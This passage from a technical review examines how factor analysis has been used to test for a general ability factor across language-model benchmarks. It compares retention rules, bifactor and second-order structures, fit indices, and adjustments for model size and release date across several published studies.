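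In the four-test example, every test could load at 0.8 on a first factor, with the mathematics tests at +0.4 and the coding tests at −0.4 on a second. These loadings predict a correlation of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 between tests of the same subject and 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 between tests of different subjects. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees makes the mathematics tests load at 0.85 on one factor and 0.28 on the other, and the coding tests do the reverse. The predicted correlations are still 0.80 and 0.48, but the rotation has replaced a general factor and a factor contrasting the two subjects with a mathematics factor and a coding factor.

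Varimax, which produces this second picture, keeps the axes at right angles and rotates them towards factors with high loadings on a few tests and low loadings on the rest. Oblimin and promax don't require right angles, so the factors can correlate. In the example, each test would then load at 0.89 on its own factor and zero on the other, and the factors would correlate at 0.6. An analyst who expects a general ability should let the factors correlate, because right-angled rotation spreads that ability across uncorrelated factors.

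The same four tests give very different figures for the variance explained by the first factor:

| Method | Share of total variance | Share of common variance |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 69% | Does not apply |
| One factor extracted | 59% | 100% |
| Two factors, unrotated | 64% | 80% |
| Two factors, varimax | 40% | 50% |

A single extracted factor always has 100% of the common variance, because the model has no other factor to share it with.

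The same effect appears in Zhu's data. The first component explained 79.4% of the total variance. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first explained 74.5% of the common variance, which is 65% of the total. Rotating those three factors to make the first as large as possible would have raised its share of the common variance above 80%. Keeping one row per base model raised the 74.5% to 90.2%, and using rank correlations raised it to 94.5%.

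### What the main studies counted

Burnell and colleagues analyzed scores from HELM and chose three factors using the Hull method, which compares fit with complexity and stops where further factors add little. In a Bayesian analysis that treated the number of factors as unknown, three was also the most likely number. But the three-factor model fit poorly by the usual standards. Its comparative fit index was 0.70 (the usual minimum is 0.95), and its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.26 (the usual maximum is 0.06). After oblimin rotation, the factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance.

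Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed 1,232 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 22 subtests and found one factor that explained 85% of the total variance. Kaiser's rule, the scree plot and a check on the correlations left over after each component all indicated one factor. Parallel analysis indicated two, almost certainly in its common-variance version, since the component version could hardly keep a factor that fails Kaiser's rule. Ilić reasonably dropped the second factor, which raised the explained variance only from 85.4% to 87%, correlated at 0.8 with the first, and was the main factor for only one test, TruthfulQA. A second data set, with 88 models and the ten language tasks of the GLUE benchmark, also gave one factor that explained 85%. These figures come from the 2023 preprint; the 2024 article with Gilles Gignac put the share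 at about 66%, and some later papers confuse the two.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight factors, including document reading, specialist knowledge, and social and ethical judgement. They chose the number of factors by combining Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above one, with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance, and they used varimax rotation. Neither criterion guards well against noise. By the random-matrix formula, about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues would exceed one in a purely random table of the same size. Some of the factors are also weakly defined; the strongest loading on social and ethical judgement, for example, is only 0.38.

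Maimon and colleagues checked their choice of eight factors by trying other numbers. With six or seven, some of the skills merged or disappeared. With nine or ten, the extra factors were redundant and the original eight changed little. The eight also reappeared when the team removed 30% of the models at random, but each of those runs shared most of its data with the full analysis. On a separate leaderboard for models that turn text into numerical vectors, the team fitted six factors to non-overlapping groups of models. The first three factors matched closely across groups, while the fifth and sixth were nearly unrelated from one group to another. The last few factors in such a solution are therefore the least trustworthy.

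*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* took its scores from Artificial Analysis and used parallel analysis to choose a single factor. Loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge.

| Study | Models × benchmarks | Main rule | Factors | Share of the first factor in total variance |
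|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 × 27 | Hull method | 3 | 33%, rotated |
| Ilić | 1,232 × 22 | Several rules | 1 | 85% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 × 44 | Kaiser and 85% of variance | 8 | Not reported |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 × 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 × 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 79%, first component |

### Why the counts differ

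Much of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. Ilić started with 60 subtests, 57 of them subjects from the multiple-choice test MMLU, so most of them share one format. The neuropsychological study used benchmarks that the field already treats as measures of intelligence. Maimon and colleagues included summarising, grammar, toxicity detection and long-document reading, so more kinds of skill could appear. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of raw language modelling, which formed a separate factor.

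The number of factors also depends on the retention rule. Requiring the factors to explain 85% of the variance would give two components instead of one for Zhu's table, since the first two explain 87%. The same rule would add a fourth factor to Burnell and colleagues' three, which explain only 82%.

More rows allow parallel analysis to detect smaller factors. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured 19 behavioural traits in many altered versions of three language models, some retrained and others only prompted differently. Parallel analysis supported three or four factors with 73 to 89 versions of a model, but one or two with 14 to 18. Rows that are near-copies of each other add little information, which is a reason for caution about Kearns's count of five factors on raw leaderboard scores.

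The range of models in the table also affects the factor count. Ilić's entries run from one million to 180 billion parameters, so differences in overall quality are much larger than any others. If general ability were spread twice as widely among the models in the four-test example, while their particular strengths in mathematics and coding stayed the same, the first eigenvalue would rise from 2.76 to 3.58 and the second would drop from 0.84 to 0.29. A retention rule would then be less likely to keep the second factor, even though coding and mathematics skills would be as distinct as before.

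Mixing model types can increase the number of factors found. Eight of Burnell and colleagues' 29 models had received instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with the language-modelling factor, which probably helps explain why the two factors were separate. An analysis of only instruction-tuned models might not separate them.

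### What a count can establish

A count of one means that the table contains no second pattern large enough for the rule to detect. Zhu notes that several capabilities that improve together over time could produce the same correlations, so a count of one does not mean that AI models have a single ability. Zhu also found that patterns too small to count as factors can still improve predictions.

A factor count also applies only to the tests in the table. The neuropsychological study gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, a puzzle in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. Their scores correlated at only 0.09 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks, ten of which had produced a single factor. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but parallel analysis might well have kept a second factor if the table of 156 models had included several puzzles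 of this kind.

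## Fitting a model with general and specific factors

In Zhu's table, most rules gave one factor and BIC gave four. Both results could be right if four narrow abilities all depend on a general one, since the number of factors does not determine how they are related. Analysts test such a claim with confirmatory factor analysis. They decide in advance which benchmarks load on which factors, set all other loadings to zero, and check whether the remaining loadings can reproduce the observed correlations.

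### Four ways to connect the factors

Suppose a score table has nine benchmarks, three each for mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Let x be an AI model's standardised score on one of them, g the model's level on the general factor, and u the part of the score unique to that benchmark.

The simplest structure is the one-factor model described earlier:

x = λg + u

Any two benchmarks then correlate at λ₁λ₂, whether or not they belong to the same domain.

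With correlated group factors, each benchmark depends only on f, the factor for its own domain:

x = λf + u

Two coding benchmarks still correlate at λ₁λ₂. A coding benchmark and a mathematics benchmark correlate at λ₁λ₂φ, where φ is the correlation between the two group factors. This structure shows how strongly the abilities correlate but doesn't explain why.

A second-order structure supplies a reason by making each group factor depend on g:

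x = λf + u, where f = γg + d

Here γ is the group factor's loading on the general factor g, and d is the part of the group factor that g does not explain. The correlation φ between two group factors is now γ₁γ₂.

A bifactor structure removes the intermediate step. Each benchmark depends directly on g and on a specific factor s for its domain, and none of these factors correlate with one another:

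x = ag + bs + u

Two benchmarks in the same domain correlate at a₁a₂ + b₁b₂, and two in different domains at a₁a₂.

Now suppose a second-order structure produced the scores. All nine benchmarks load at 0.8 on their group factors, and the mathematics, coding and knowledge factors load at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on g. Two benchmarks in the same domain correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark correlate at 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.46. The same calculation gives 0.40 for mathematics and knowledge, and 0.36 for coding and knowledge.

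| Structure | Correlation within a domain | Correlation between domains | Parameters | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | λ₁λ₂ | λ₁λ₂ | 18 | 27 |
| Correlated group factors | λ₁λ₂ | λ₁λ₂φ | 21 | 24 |
| Second-order | λ₁λ₂ | λ₁λ₂γ₁γ₂ | 21 | 24 |
| Bifactor | a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ | a₁a₂ | 27 | 18 |

A model's degrees of freedom are the number of observed quantities minus the number of estimated parameters. Nine benchmarks provide 36 correlations and nine variances, or 45 observed quantities in total. A model with more degrees of freedom makes more predictions that the data could contradict.

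The one-factor structure can't reproduce the correlations in the example. Its best-fitting loadings are about 0.73 for mathematics, 0.69 for coding and 0.62 for knowledge. These predict a correlation of 0.38 between two knowledge benchmarks (the true value is 0.64) and 0.51 between mathematics and coding (the true value is 0.46). The other three structures all reproduce the correlations exactly, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

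*Full-information item bifactor model for mathematical ability assessment*, a study of school testing in China, points out that in a second-order structure the general factor affects each question only through a group factor. The coding factor f therefore includes general ability, while s excludes it. An AI model with high g and average s would be good at coding, but no better than its general ability would suggest.

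### Why three group factors can't test the general factor

The group factors in the example correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. A second-order structure fits three loadings to these three correlations, so the fit is exact whatever produced them, as it is for a single factor with three benchmarks.

The 24 degrees of freedom in the table therefore test only whether the nine benchmarks belong to the three groups, not whether a general factor explains why the groups correlate. *Looking beyond seeing*, a study of spatial ability in people, makes the same point about its own three-factor model, which had 11 degrees of freedom both with and without a second-order factor.

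Having only two group factors is worse, because the single correlation between them can't determine both of their loadings on the general factor. *Validation of the German Version of the Creative Imagination Scale* avoided this by setting the leftover variance of one group factor to zero, which gave a model statistically equivalent to one with two correlated factors.

Four group factors have six correlations among them and four loadings on the general factor, which leaves two predictions to test. In general, k group factors leave k(k − 3)/2 predictions, so six factors leave nine. A score table used to test for a general factor should therefore cover at least four domains, preferably with three or more benchmarks in each.

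Three correlations can still produce an impossible answer. If they were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the factor involved in both 0.9 correlations would have γ² = 0.9 × 0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 1.16, so its leftover part d would need a variance of −0.16. A negative variance usually means that the structure is wrong or that the data can't separate nearly identical factors.

### From second-order to bifactor loadings

The Schmid–Leiman transformation rewrites a second-order structure as a bifactor one. Substituting the equation for f into the equation for x gives

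x = λγg + λd + u

The variance of d is 1 − γ², because f has a variance of 1. Dividing d by its standard deviation turns it into a standardised specific factor s, which gives the loadings

a = λγ and b = λ√(1 − γ²)

For mathematics, a = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and b = 0.8 × √0.19 = 0.35.

| Domain | General loading | Specific loading | Variance from general factor | Variance from specific factor | Unique variance |
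|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Coding | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Knowledge | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

All nine benchmarks loaded equally on their group factors. However, the mathematics benchmarks measure mostly general ability, while the knowledge benchmarks measure general ability and knowledge in roughly equal parts.

Analysts can also apply the transformation without choosing the groups in advance. The usual software routine extracts group factors and rotates them so that they can correlate. It then factors those correlations to obtain a general factor and removes the general factor's share from each group factor (O'Connor, 2026, *Descriptions of the EFA and BIFACTOR methods*).

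### How much of a total score is general ability

Leaderboards often average a model's scores into a single number. Omega hierarchical is the share of the variance in that average that comes from the general factor. The calculation uses the sum of the general loadings, because the general factor moves all the scores in the same direction.

In the example, the general loadings add up to 3 × (0.72 + 0.64 + 0.56) = 5.76, and squaring this gives 33.18. The specific factors contribute 6.11, which is the sum over domains of (3b)². The nine unique parts contribute 9 × 0.36 = 3.24. The total variance is 42.52, so

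omega hierarchical = 33.18 ÷ 42.52 = 0.78

The general factor accounts for 41% of the variance of a single benchmark on average, but 78% of the variance of the total score, because the unique parts largely cancel when the scores are added. The correlation between the total score and the general factor is therefore the square root of 0.78, or 0.88.

More benchmarks from the same three domains would raise omega hierarchical only slightly, to a limit of 0.84, because adding benchmarks within a domain doesn't average out its specific factor. New domains would raise it further. Even when omega hierarchical is high, an AI model's abilities can differ substantially from one another. In the example, two AI models with the same total could differ considerably in knowledge and coding.

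The same analysis applies to domain averages. In the average of the three mathematics benchmarks, g accounts for 68% of the variance and the mathematics-specific factor for 16%. For knowledge, the shares are 41% and 43%. A leaderboard's "mathematics score" would therefore add little information about mathematics to the overall score, while its "knowledge score" would add more about knowledge.

### Estimating the loadings

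Maximum likelihood is the usual method for fitting the model to benchmark totals. The software tries different loadings and unique variances until it finds those under which the observed correlations are most probable. O'Connor notes that the method assumes normally distributed scores, and that it can fail or return negative unique variances when the sample is small or noisy. Benchmarks where many AI models score near full marks violate the normality assumption.

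Answers to single questions need a different method because they are either right or wrong. Analysts often assume that each answer reflects a continuous tendency and is right when that tendency passes a threshold. A tetrachoric correlation estimates the correlation between two such tendencies. Suppose half of the AI models answer each of two questions correctly, and a third of the models answer both correctly. The ordinary correlation between the right-or-wrong answers is 0.33, but the tetrachoric correlation is 0.50. Using ordinary correlations would make the loadings too small.

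Weighted least squares then finds the loadings whose implied correlations best match the tetrachoric correlations, giving more weight to those estimated more precisely. Thirty questions have 435 correlations, and the full set of weights has 94,830 distinct entries because it also covers how the errors in different correlations are related. The diagonally weighted version uses only the 435 entries for the precision of each correlation.

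Item response models are fitted directly to the answers instead of to the correlations. Each AI model's abilities are unknown, so the calculation has to average over every combination they could take. With one general and six specific factors, and ten possible levels for each, that means ten million combinations for every AI model. Stochastic methods such as Metropolis–Hastings Robbins–Monro avoid averaging over them all by drawing plausible abilities at random, adjusting the question parameters slightly to fit them, and repeating with smaller and smaller adjustments.

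### Measuring fit

Maximum likelihood also produces a χ² statistic, which grows with the gap between the observed correlations and those the structure implies. Its size also depends on the number of rows, so analysts usually report three other indices with it.

RMSEA measures misfit per degree of freedom:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) ÷ (df × (n − 1)))

where df is the degrees of freedom, n is the number of rows, and a negative numerator counts as zero. CFI measures how much better the structure does than one in which no benchmarks correlate at all:

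CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) ÷ (χ²₀ − df₀)

where χ²₀ and df₀ belong to the structure without correlations. SRMR is roughly the typical difference between an observed correlation and the implied one. Common rules of thumb call for an RMSEA of at most 0.06, a CFI of at least 0.95 and an SRMR of at most 0.08, although some researchers accept an RMSEA of up to 0.08.

With many rows, the one-factor structure in the nine-benchmark example has an RMSEA of 0.19, a CFI of 0.78 and an SRMR of 0.09. It fails all three tests, but it fails the SRMR test only narrowly, because most pairs of benchmarks come from different domains and the structure reproduces their correlations fairly closely.

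The thresholds don't transfer directly to AI data. Hardy and colleagues point out that researchers calibrated them on samples of 200 to 500 rows and fewer than 30 variables, whereas leaderboards can have thousands of rows.

### Why a bifactor structure often fits better even when it is wrong

The second-order structure is a bifactor structure in which the ratio of the general loading to the specific loading is the same for every benchmark within a domain. In the example, the ratio is 2.06 for mathematics, 1.33 for coding and 0.98 for knowledge. The unrestricted bifactor structure lets the ratio vary between benchmarks in the same domain. This adds six parameters here and improves the fit whenever the ratios differ, whatever the cause.

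Suppose two of the three coding benchmarks run on the same harness, which raises their correlation from 0.64 to 0.74 and changes nothing else. A second-order structure with loadings that match the three coding correlations predicts that the first two coding benchmarks correlate with mathematics at 0.50 and the third at 0.43, when all three actually correlate with it at 0.46. The bifactor structure reproduces every correlation exactly by keeping the general loadings at 0.64 and changing the specific loadings from 0.48 each to 0.57, 0.57 and 0.40. An analyst who compared only the fit would choose the bifactor structure and mistake the effect of the harness for coding ability.

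*The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* compared the two structures across many batteries of human ability tests, and the bifactor structure fitted better in 164 of 166 comparisons. A better fit is weak evidence that the bifactor structure is true, because the bifactor model's extra parameters can also absorb effects such as that of the shared harness.

*Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* considers another possibility, that abilities might strengthen one another directly, as reading helps a pupil learn history, with no general factor behind them. A bifactor model can fit data from such a network of abilities quite well.

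One remedy is to estimate the loadings on some AI models and check the fit on models from other families. This exposes a structure that has fitted chance patterns. However, the check can't detect the effect of the shared harness in the example, because the held-out models would run on it too. Testing for that effect requires rerunning one of the benchmarks on different software.

Another remedy is to assign questions to benchmarks at random and fit the structure again. If the fit hardly changes, most of the original fit came from the structure's flexibility or its general factor rather than from how the questions were grouped.

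### A structure borrowed from human intelligence tests

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model is a detailed psychological theory of how human abilities divide, and it builds on John Carroll's three levels. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tested whether part of this theory describes language models. They chose 12 tests and assigned three each to fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. They fitted a second-order structure with these four group factors under one general factor.

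They used the 591 leaderboard models mentioned earlier, which they had selected by clustering near-copies and then comparing names and sizes. Two looser selection rules, which kept 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave similar results.

The second-order structure failed, as two of the four group factors had negative residual variances. The published correlations suggest this happened because the fluid reasoning tests had more in common with tests in other groups than with each other, and no factor can represent such a group. The three tests correlated with one another at an average of 0.55, but with the reading tests at 0.71 and the knowledge tests at 0.74. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, was classed as a reasoning test, yet it correlated at 0.95 with the reading test WinoGrande and at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests.

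Ilić and Gignac then ran a parallel analysis, which suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. A two-factor model fitted little better. Its factors correlated at 0.78, and HellaSwag had a loading of 1.07 on the first, a sign of an unstable solution.

The researchers settled on a bifactor model, with a general factor for all 12 tests and a single specific factor that combined reading with specialist knowledge. They also let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explained: two school history tests (which correlated at 0.97), two sets of mathematics questions, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande. With these additions, the CFI was 0.984 and the SRMR 0.025, but the RMSEA was 0.089, above even the looser limit. They accepted the model because simulations suggest that RMSEA is too sensitive to small links between pairs of tests.

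Loadings on the general factor averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. The highest was for a set of questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics. Loadings on the specific factors averaged 0.50. Omega hierarchical was 0.94, compared with the mid to high 0.80s for typical human test batteries.

There is good evidence for a strong general factor but weaker evidence for this exact structure. Ilić and Gignac added the specific factor and the links after seeing the correlations, then tested the revised model on the same data. The high omega also depends on the choice of tests. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, and the three composites for specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly equivalent tests.

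The same problem occurs in human data, so the failure does not show that AI abilities differ from human ones. *Cross-National Generalizability of WISC-V and CHC Broad Ability Constructs* examined a children's intelligence test in France, Spain and the United States. In all three countries, the second-order structure gave fluid reasoning a negative residual variance. Several group factors correlated at more than 0.9, and the study concluded that the data could not separate them.

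Some researchers have applied the human structure to AI without testing it on AI scores. *M3GIA* (2024), a multilingual benchmark that combines text and images, fitted a second-order structure to people's results on 18 kinds of task. For each language, it used 60 people to build the structure and another 20 to check it. Researchers can also use the resulting formula to compute a general ability score for AI models. Sixty people is a small sample for a structure with about 41 parameters. The larger problem is that weights derived from people measure general ability in AI models only if the tasks relate to one another in the same way in AI models as in people.

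*CogBattery* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that tasks psychologists group together also group together in AI models. It tested language models on tasks from cognitive psychology and found that correlations within and between the psychologists' groups differed by only 0.02. Two working-memory tasks that correlated at 0.32 in people correlated at 0.08 in AI models, although the models' scores were highly reliable.

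The study also predicted task scores for model families left out of the fitting. Adding a model's results on the other tasks in the same group reduced the typical error by 3% compared with using the first principal component alone, with a margin of error from a 6% increase to a 6% reduction. The human groupings therefore have little demonstrated value for prediction, but *CogBattery* cautions that its test could not establish that models lack the corresponding abilities.

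### Six structures compared on one leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues made the most thorough comparison so far, using about 88 million answers to individual questions from 4,287 models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard's six benchmarks cover specialist knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), reasoning about short stories (MuSR), competition mathematics (MATH) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

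The structures were the four described above plus two others. One has a separate factor for each benchmark and no correlations between the factors, which is the structure people assume when they read each leaderboard score as a measure of a different ability. The other is a bifactor structure whose specific factors can correlate.

Because fitting all 20,743 questions at once would have been impractical, Hardy and colleagues drew a small sample of questions from each benchmark, fitted all six structures, and repeated this 400 times. They used both diagonally weighted least squares and the Metropolis–Hastings Robbins–Monro method. They also repeated the fits with the benchmark labels shuffled among the questions.

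They measured prediction with AUC, the probability that a structure assigns a higher predicted chance of success to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the table, RMSEA and CFI come from weighted least squares, while the AUC values combine both methods.

| Structure | RMSEA | RMSEA, shuffled labels | CFI | CFI, shuffled labels | Held-out AUC |
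|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent benchmark factors | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| One factor | 0.059 | Unaffected | 0.76 | Unaffected | 0.90 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.054 | 0.059 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Second-order | 0.054 | 0.059 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Bifactor | 0.049 | 0.058 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The structure with independent factors fits the correlations worst, so the benchmarks measure overlapping abilities. It still predicts held-out answers as well as the bifactor structure does, probably because an AI model's other answers on a benchmark provide most of the information needed to predict its next answer there. The AUC on held-out answers is therefore little evidence of whether a structure can predict one benchmark from another.

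The second-order result is the best evidence for a general factor. The second-order model has to reproduce the 15 correlations among the six benchmark factors with only six loadings, so it could have fitted worse than the model that estimates all 15 freely. It fitted almost as well, with a CFI of 0.803 compared with 0.804.

The two structures with freely correlated factors predicted held-out answers much worse, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.77. Hardy and colleagues attribute results like these to overfitting, but the structure with correlated benchmark factors has only nine more parameters than the second-order one, and the sample has thousands of rows. Unstable estimates of the AI models' abilities may explain part of the drop.

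Hardy and colleagues chose the bifactor structure for the rest of their work, including a regression of the factors on model size, because they judged that it gave the best balance of fit, prediction, simplicity and ease of interpretation. In likelihood tests, it also fit better than every simpler structure in all of the samples. These tests are less decisive than they sound, because they tend to favor the bifactor structure anyway and because thousands of related models make small differences look significant.

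Shuffling the benchmark labels tested how much of the good fit came from flexibility. With random labels, the bifactor structure still had an RMSEA of 0.058, within the usual limit. Its CFI was 0.80, compared with 0.76 for the one-factor structure, so it kept nearly half of its advantage over a single factor. The correlated bifactor structure with random labels had the same RMSEA as the ordinary bifactor structure with the correct labels, and a higher CFI. Some of the advantage that remained over a single factor may be real, since about one in seven pairs of questions sharing a random label would still come from the same benchmark. Even so, an RMSEA below 0.06 is not enough to show that the benchmarks define separate abilities.

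The specific factors were also hard to measure. In held-out data, reliability (where 1 means no measurement error) was 0.85 for the general factor, 0.68 for the factor specific to IFEval, 0.62 for the one specific to MATH, and between 0.25 and 0.29 for the other four specific factors. Each fit used only a small sample of questions, and longer tests would be more reliable. With these data, an analyst could describe an AI model's general ability, instruction following and mathematics with some confidence, but not its specific strength in graduate-level science or story reasoning.

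### Correlations that no structure explained

All six structures underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks correlate. Hardy and colleagues found this using modification indices, which estimate how much the fit would improve if two questions could correlate beyond what the factors explain. They also estimated the size of this extra correlation for each pair and averaged the results over the samples.

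Two questions may be more correlated than the model predicts because both depend on a trait that it leaves out, such as a tendency to give answers in the format that the marking software expects. If both questions load at 0.3 on this trait, it adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to their correlation, even if they test unrelated subjects. Modification indices can show which questions have this extra correlation but not what causes it.

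Benchmark totals also have correlations that a general factor doesn't explain. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* corrected scores on the same six benchmarks for guessing, fitted a single factor to them, and reached a good fit only after four rounds of changes based on modification indices. MuSR had the most links to other benchmarks beyond the general factor. GPQA and MMLU-Pro also stayed linked to each other, which the study attributes to their shared reliance on accurate knowledge. A one-factor model of six benchmarks has only nine degrees of freedom. If each round added one link, the final model had five left, which makes its good fit less impressive.

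These leftovers matter for the general factor too. A trait that affects only two benchmarks leaves an unexplained correlation between them, but a trait that affects all six raises every correlation and becomes part of g. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that bifactor structures tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has yet established whether they also do this for language models.

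## Separating a general ability from model size, release date and shared investment

Larger models do better than smaller ones on almost every benchmark, and newer models do better than older ones. A general factor found across models may therefore reflect little more than their size or age.

### How a trend creates a general factor

Suppose a score table contains equal numbers of AI models from two generations. Within each generation, any two benchmarks correlate at only 0.2. The newer generation's average on every benchmark is three within-generation standard deviations above the older one's.

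When an analyst pools the two generations, each generation's average lies 1.5 standard deviations from the overall average. The gap therefore adds 1.5² = 9/4 to the variance of every benchmark, and the same amount to the covariance between any two. The pooled correlation is

(0.2 + 9/4) ÷ (1 + 9/4) = 0.75

With twelve benchmarks, the first component would explain 27% of the variance within either generation and 77% when the two generations are pooled, close to the 79% in Zhu's data. Even if the benchmarks were uncorrelated within each generation, the pooled correlations would be 0.69 and the first component would explain 72% of the variance.

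A gradual trend works in the same way. If release date explains a share R² of the variance of each benchmark, and the parts it doesn't explain correlate at r, the pooled correlation is

R² + (1 − R²)r

In the example, R² is 0.69 and r is 0.2, which again gives a pooled correlation of 0.75. An analyst who knows the pooled correlation and R² can solve for r, the correlation among models of the same age. Size can replace release date in the formula.

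### Adjusting for model size

Kearns argues that the general factors in earlier studies are largely a proxy for model size. He tested this on 4,395 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. He used their scores on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, counting objects and tracking items as they change places. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64.

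For each task, he first fitted a curve predicting the score from the logarithm of the parameter count. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the task. He then subtracted the predicted scores and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of 19, so the first component's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49%.

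The formula above gives nearly the same result. If size explains 30% of the variance of a typical task, the remaining correlation should be (0.64 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.49. Size would have to explain 64% of the variance of a typical task to account for the whole correlation, and it explained less than that for every task. But parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale because it leaves out how much data and computation went into training, so a better measure might explain more.

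Kearns bases his stronger claim on the structured capabilities model, a factor model that includes size. In an ordinary factor model of the raw percentages, one factor held 72% of the common variance. In the structured model, the largest factor held only 41%, and he concluded that the dominant factor had been an illusion created by size. But the structured model also replaces the percentages with guess-corrected logits. When he fitted the logit version without the size term, its factors hardly differed from those of the structured model.

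| Scores | Size in the model | Largest shares of common variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw percentages | No | 72%, 16% |
| Logits | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Logits | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Using logits split the dominant factor, and also adjusting for model size changed almost nothing. Zhu had believed that correcting for size cut the factor's share from 72% to 41%, and set a threshold for the effect of release date partly on that basis. Zhu later acknowledged the mistake.

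The size term changes so little because the structured model doesn't remove size from the scores. It makes each factor depend on size:

f = w log n + ε

where n is the number of parameters, w is how strongly size affects the factor, and ε is the rest. Differences that come from size are still part of f, so the loadings can stay much as they were.

The size term improved BIC by about 3,260, so size helps to predict the scores, but this doesn't show that the general factor is only size. Most other measures of fit got slightly worse, with RMSEA rising from 0.062 to 0.068. In the structured model, the five factors have to account for the associations between size and all 19 tasks, and some tasks evidently depend on size in ways that the factors don't capture.

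The split into 41%, 36% and 14% doesn't rule out a general factor either, because Kearns allowed his factors to correlate, and correlated factors can share a general one, as the mathematics and coding factors did in the earlier four-test example. Testing for one properly would mean factoring the correlations among his five factors. Those correlations are unlikely to be near zero. Size explained 38% of the variance of his largest factor and 55% of the next, which would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.46 between those two.

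He interprets the largest factor as simple listing and parsing, the next as reasoning combined with a sense of meaning, and the smallest as keeping track of several steps. Each starts to rise at a larger model size than the one before. This order could reflect the tasks' difficulty as much as their content, since small models all score about the same on a hard task, whatever ability it tests.

A simpler check is how much of the variance in the earlier general factors model size explains. According to Kearns, size explained 25% of the variance in the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found. In Burnell and colleagues' study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, so size explained 49% of its variance. For the dominant factor in Kearns's own raw percentages, the figure was 47%. If these factors were simply proxies for size, the figures should be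 much closer to 100%.

### Adjusting for release date

Most companies don't publish the parameter counts of their leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date rather than model size. Date explained about half of the variance in the first factor's scores. Zhu regressed each of the twelve benchmarks on release date, kept the part that date didn't predict, and repeated the factor analysis on the 96 complete rows. The first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

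Resampling the rows gave a 95% interval of −5.3 to +32.7 percentage points for this 14.9-point drop, so the data are compatible with no drop. Before the analysis, Zhu had set 15 points as the smallest drop that would count as confirmation, and therefore reported the test as failed. The drop was 24.1 points with one row per base model and 16.5 points among the 58 rows with known training computation.

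Adjusting for release date lowers the covariance between two benchmarks by the product of their date slopes and the variance of release date. If the general factor reflected only the trend over time, each benchmark's loading would be proportional to its date slope, and the adjustment would remove the factor entirely.

Zhu expects the first factor's share of common variance to collapse in that case, but the share can fall only modestly even when date explains much of the general factor. In the original analysis, the three factors held 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32 units of common variance. If date explained half of the first factor and none of the others, the first would keep about 3.9 of the remaining 6.6 units, or 59%, which is almost exactly the observed figure. If date explained all of the first factor, the second would become the largest, with 2.34 of the remaining 2.66 units, and the largest factor's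 share would rise to 88%.

In the 58 rows with known training computation, adjusting for date and computation together lowered the largest factor's share by 9.3 points, less than the 16.5 points for date alone. Zhu suggests that the two predictors split the variance they have in common, but adding a predictor to a regression can't reduce the variance it explains in the data it was fitted to. The joint adjustment must have removed at least as much variance from each benchmark, and the share fell less because more of that variance came from the smaller factors. The average correlation between benchmarks after adjustment, which Kearns reported for size, would be easier to interpret.

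Parallel analysis of the date-adjusted scores still retained one general factor. When Zhu extracted three factors instead, the one covering physics and hard reasoning correlated at 0.67 with a factor for practical, multi-step work and at 0.72 with a factor for academic knowledge. The date adjustment used linear regression, so it may have left part of any curved trend in the scores.

### How each factor changes with size

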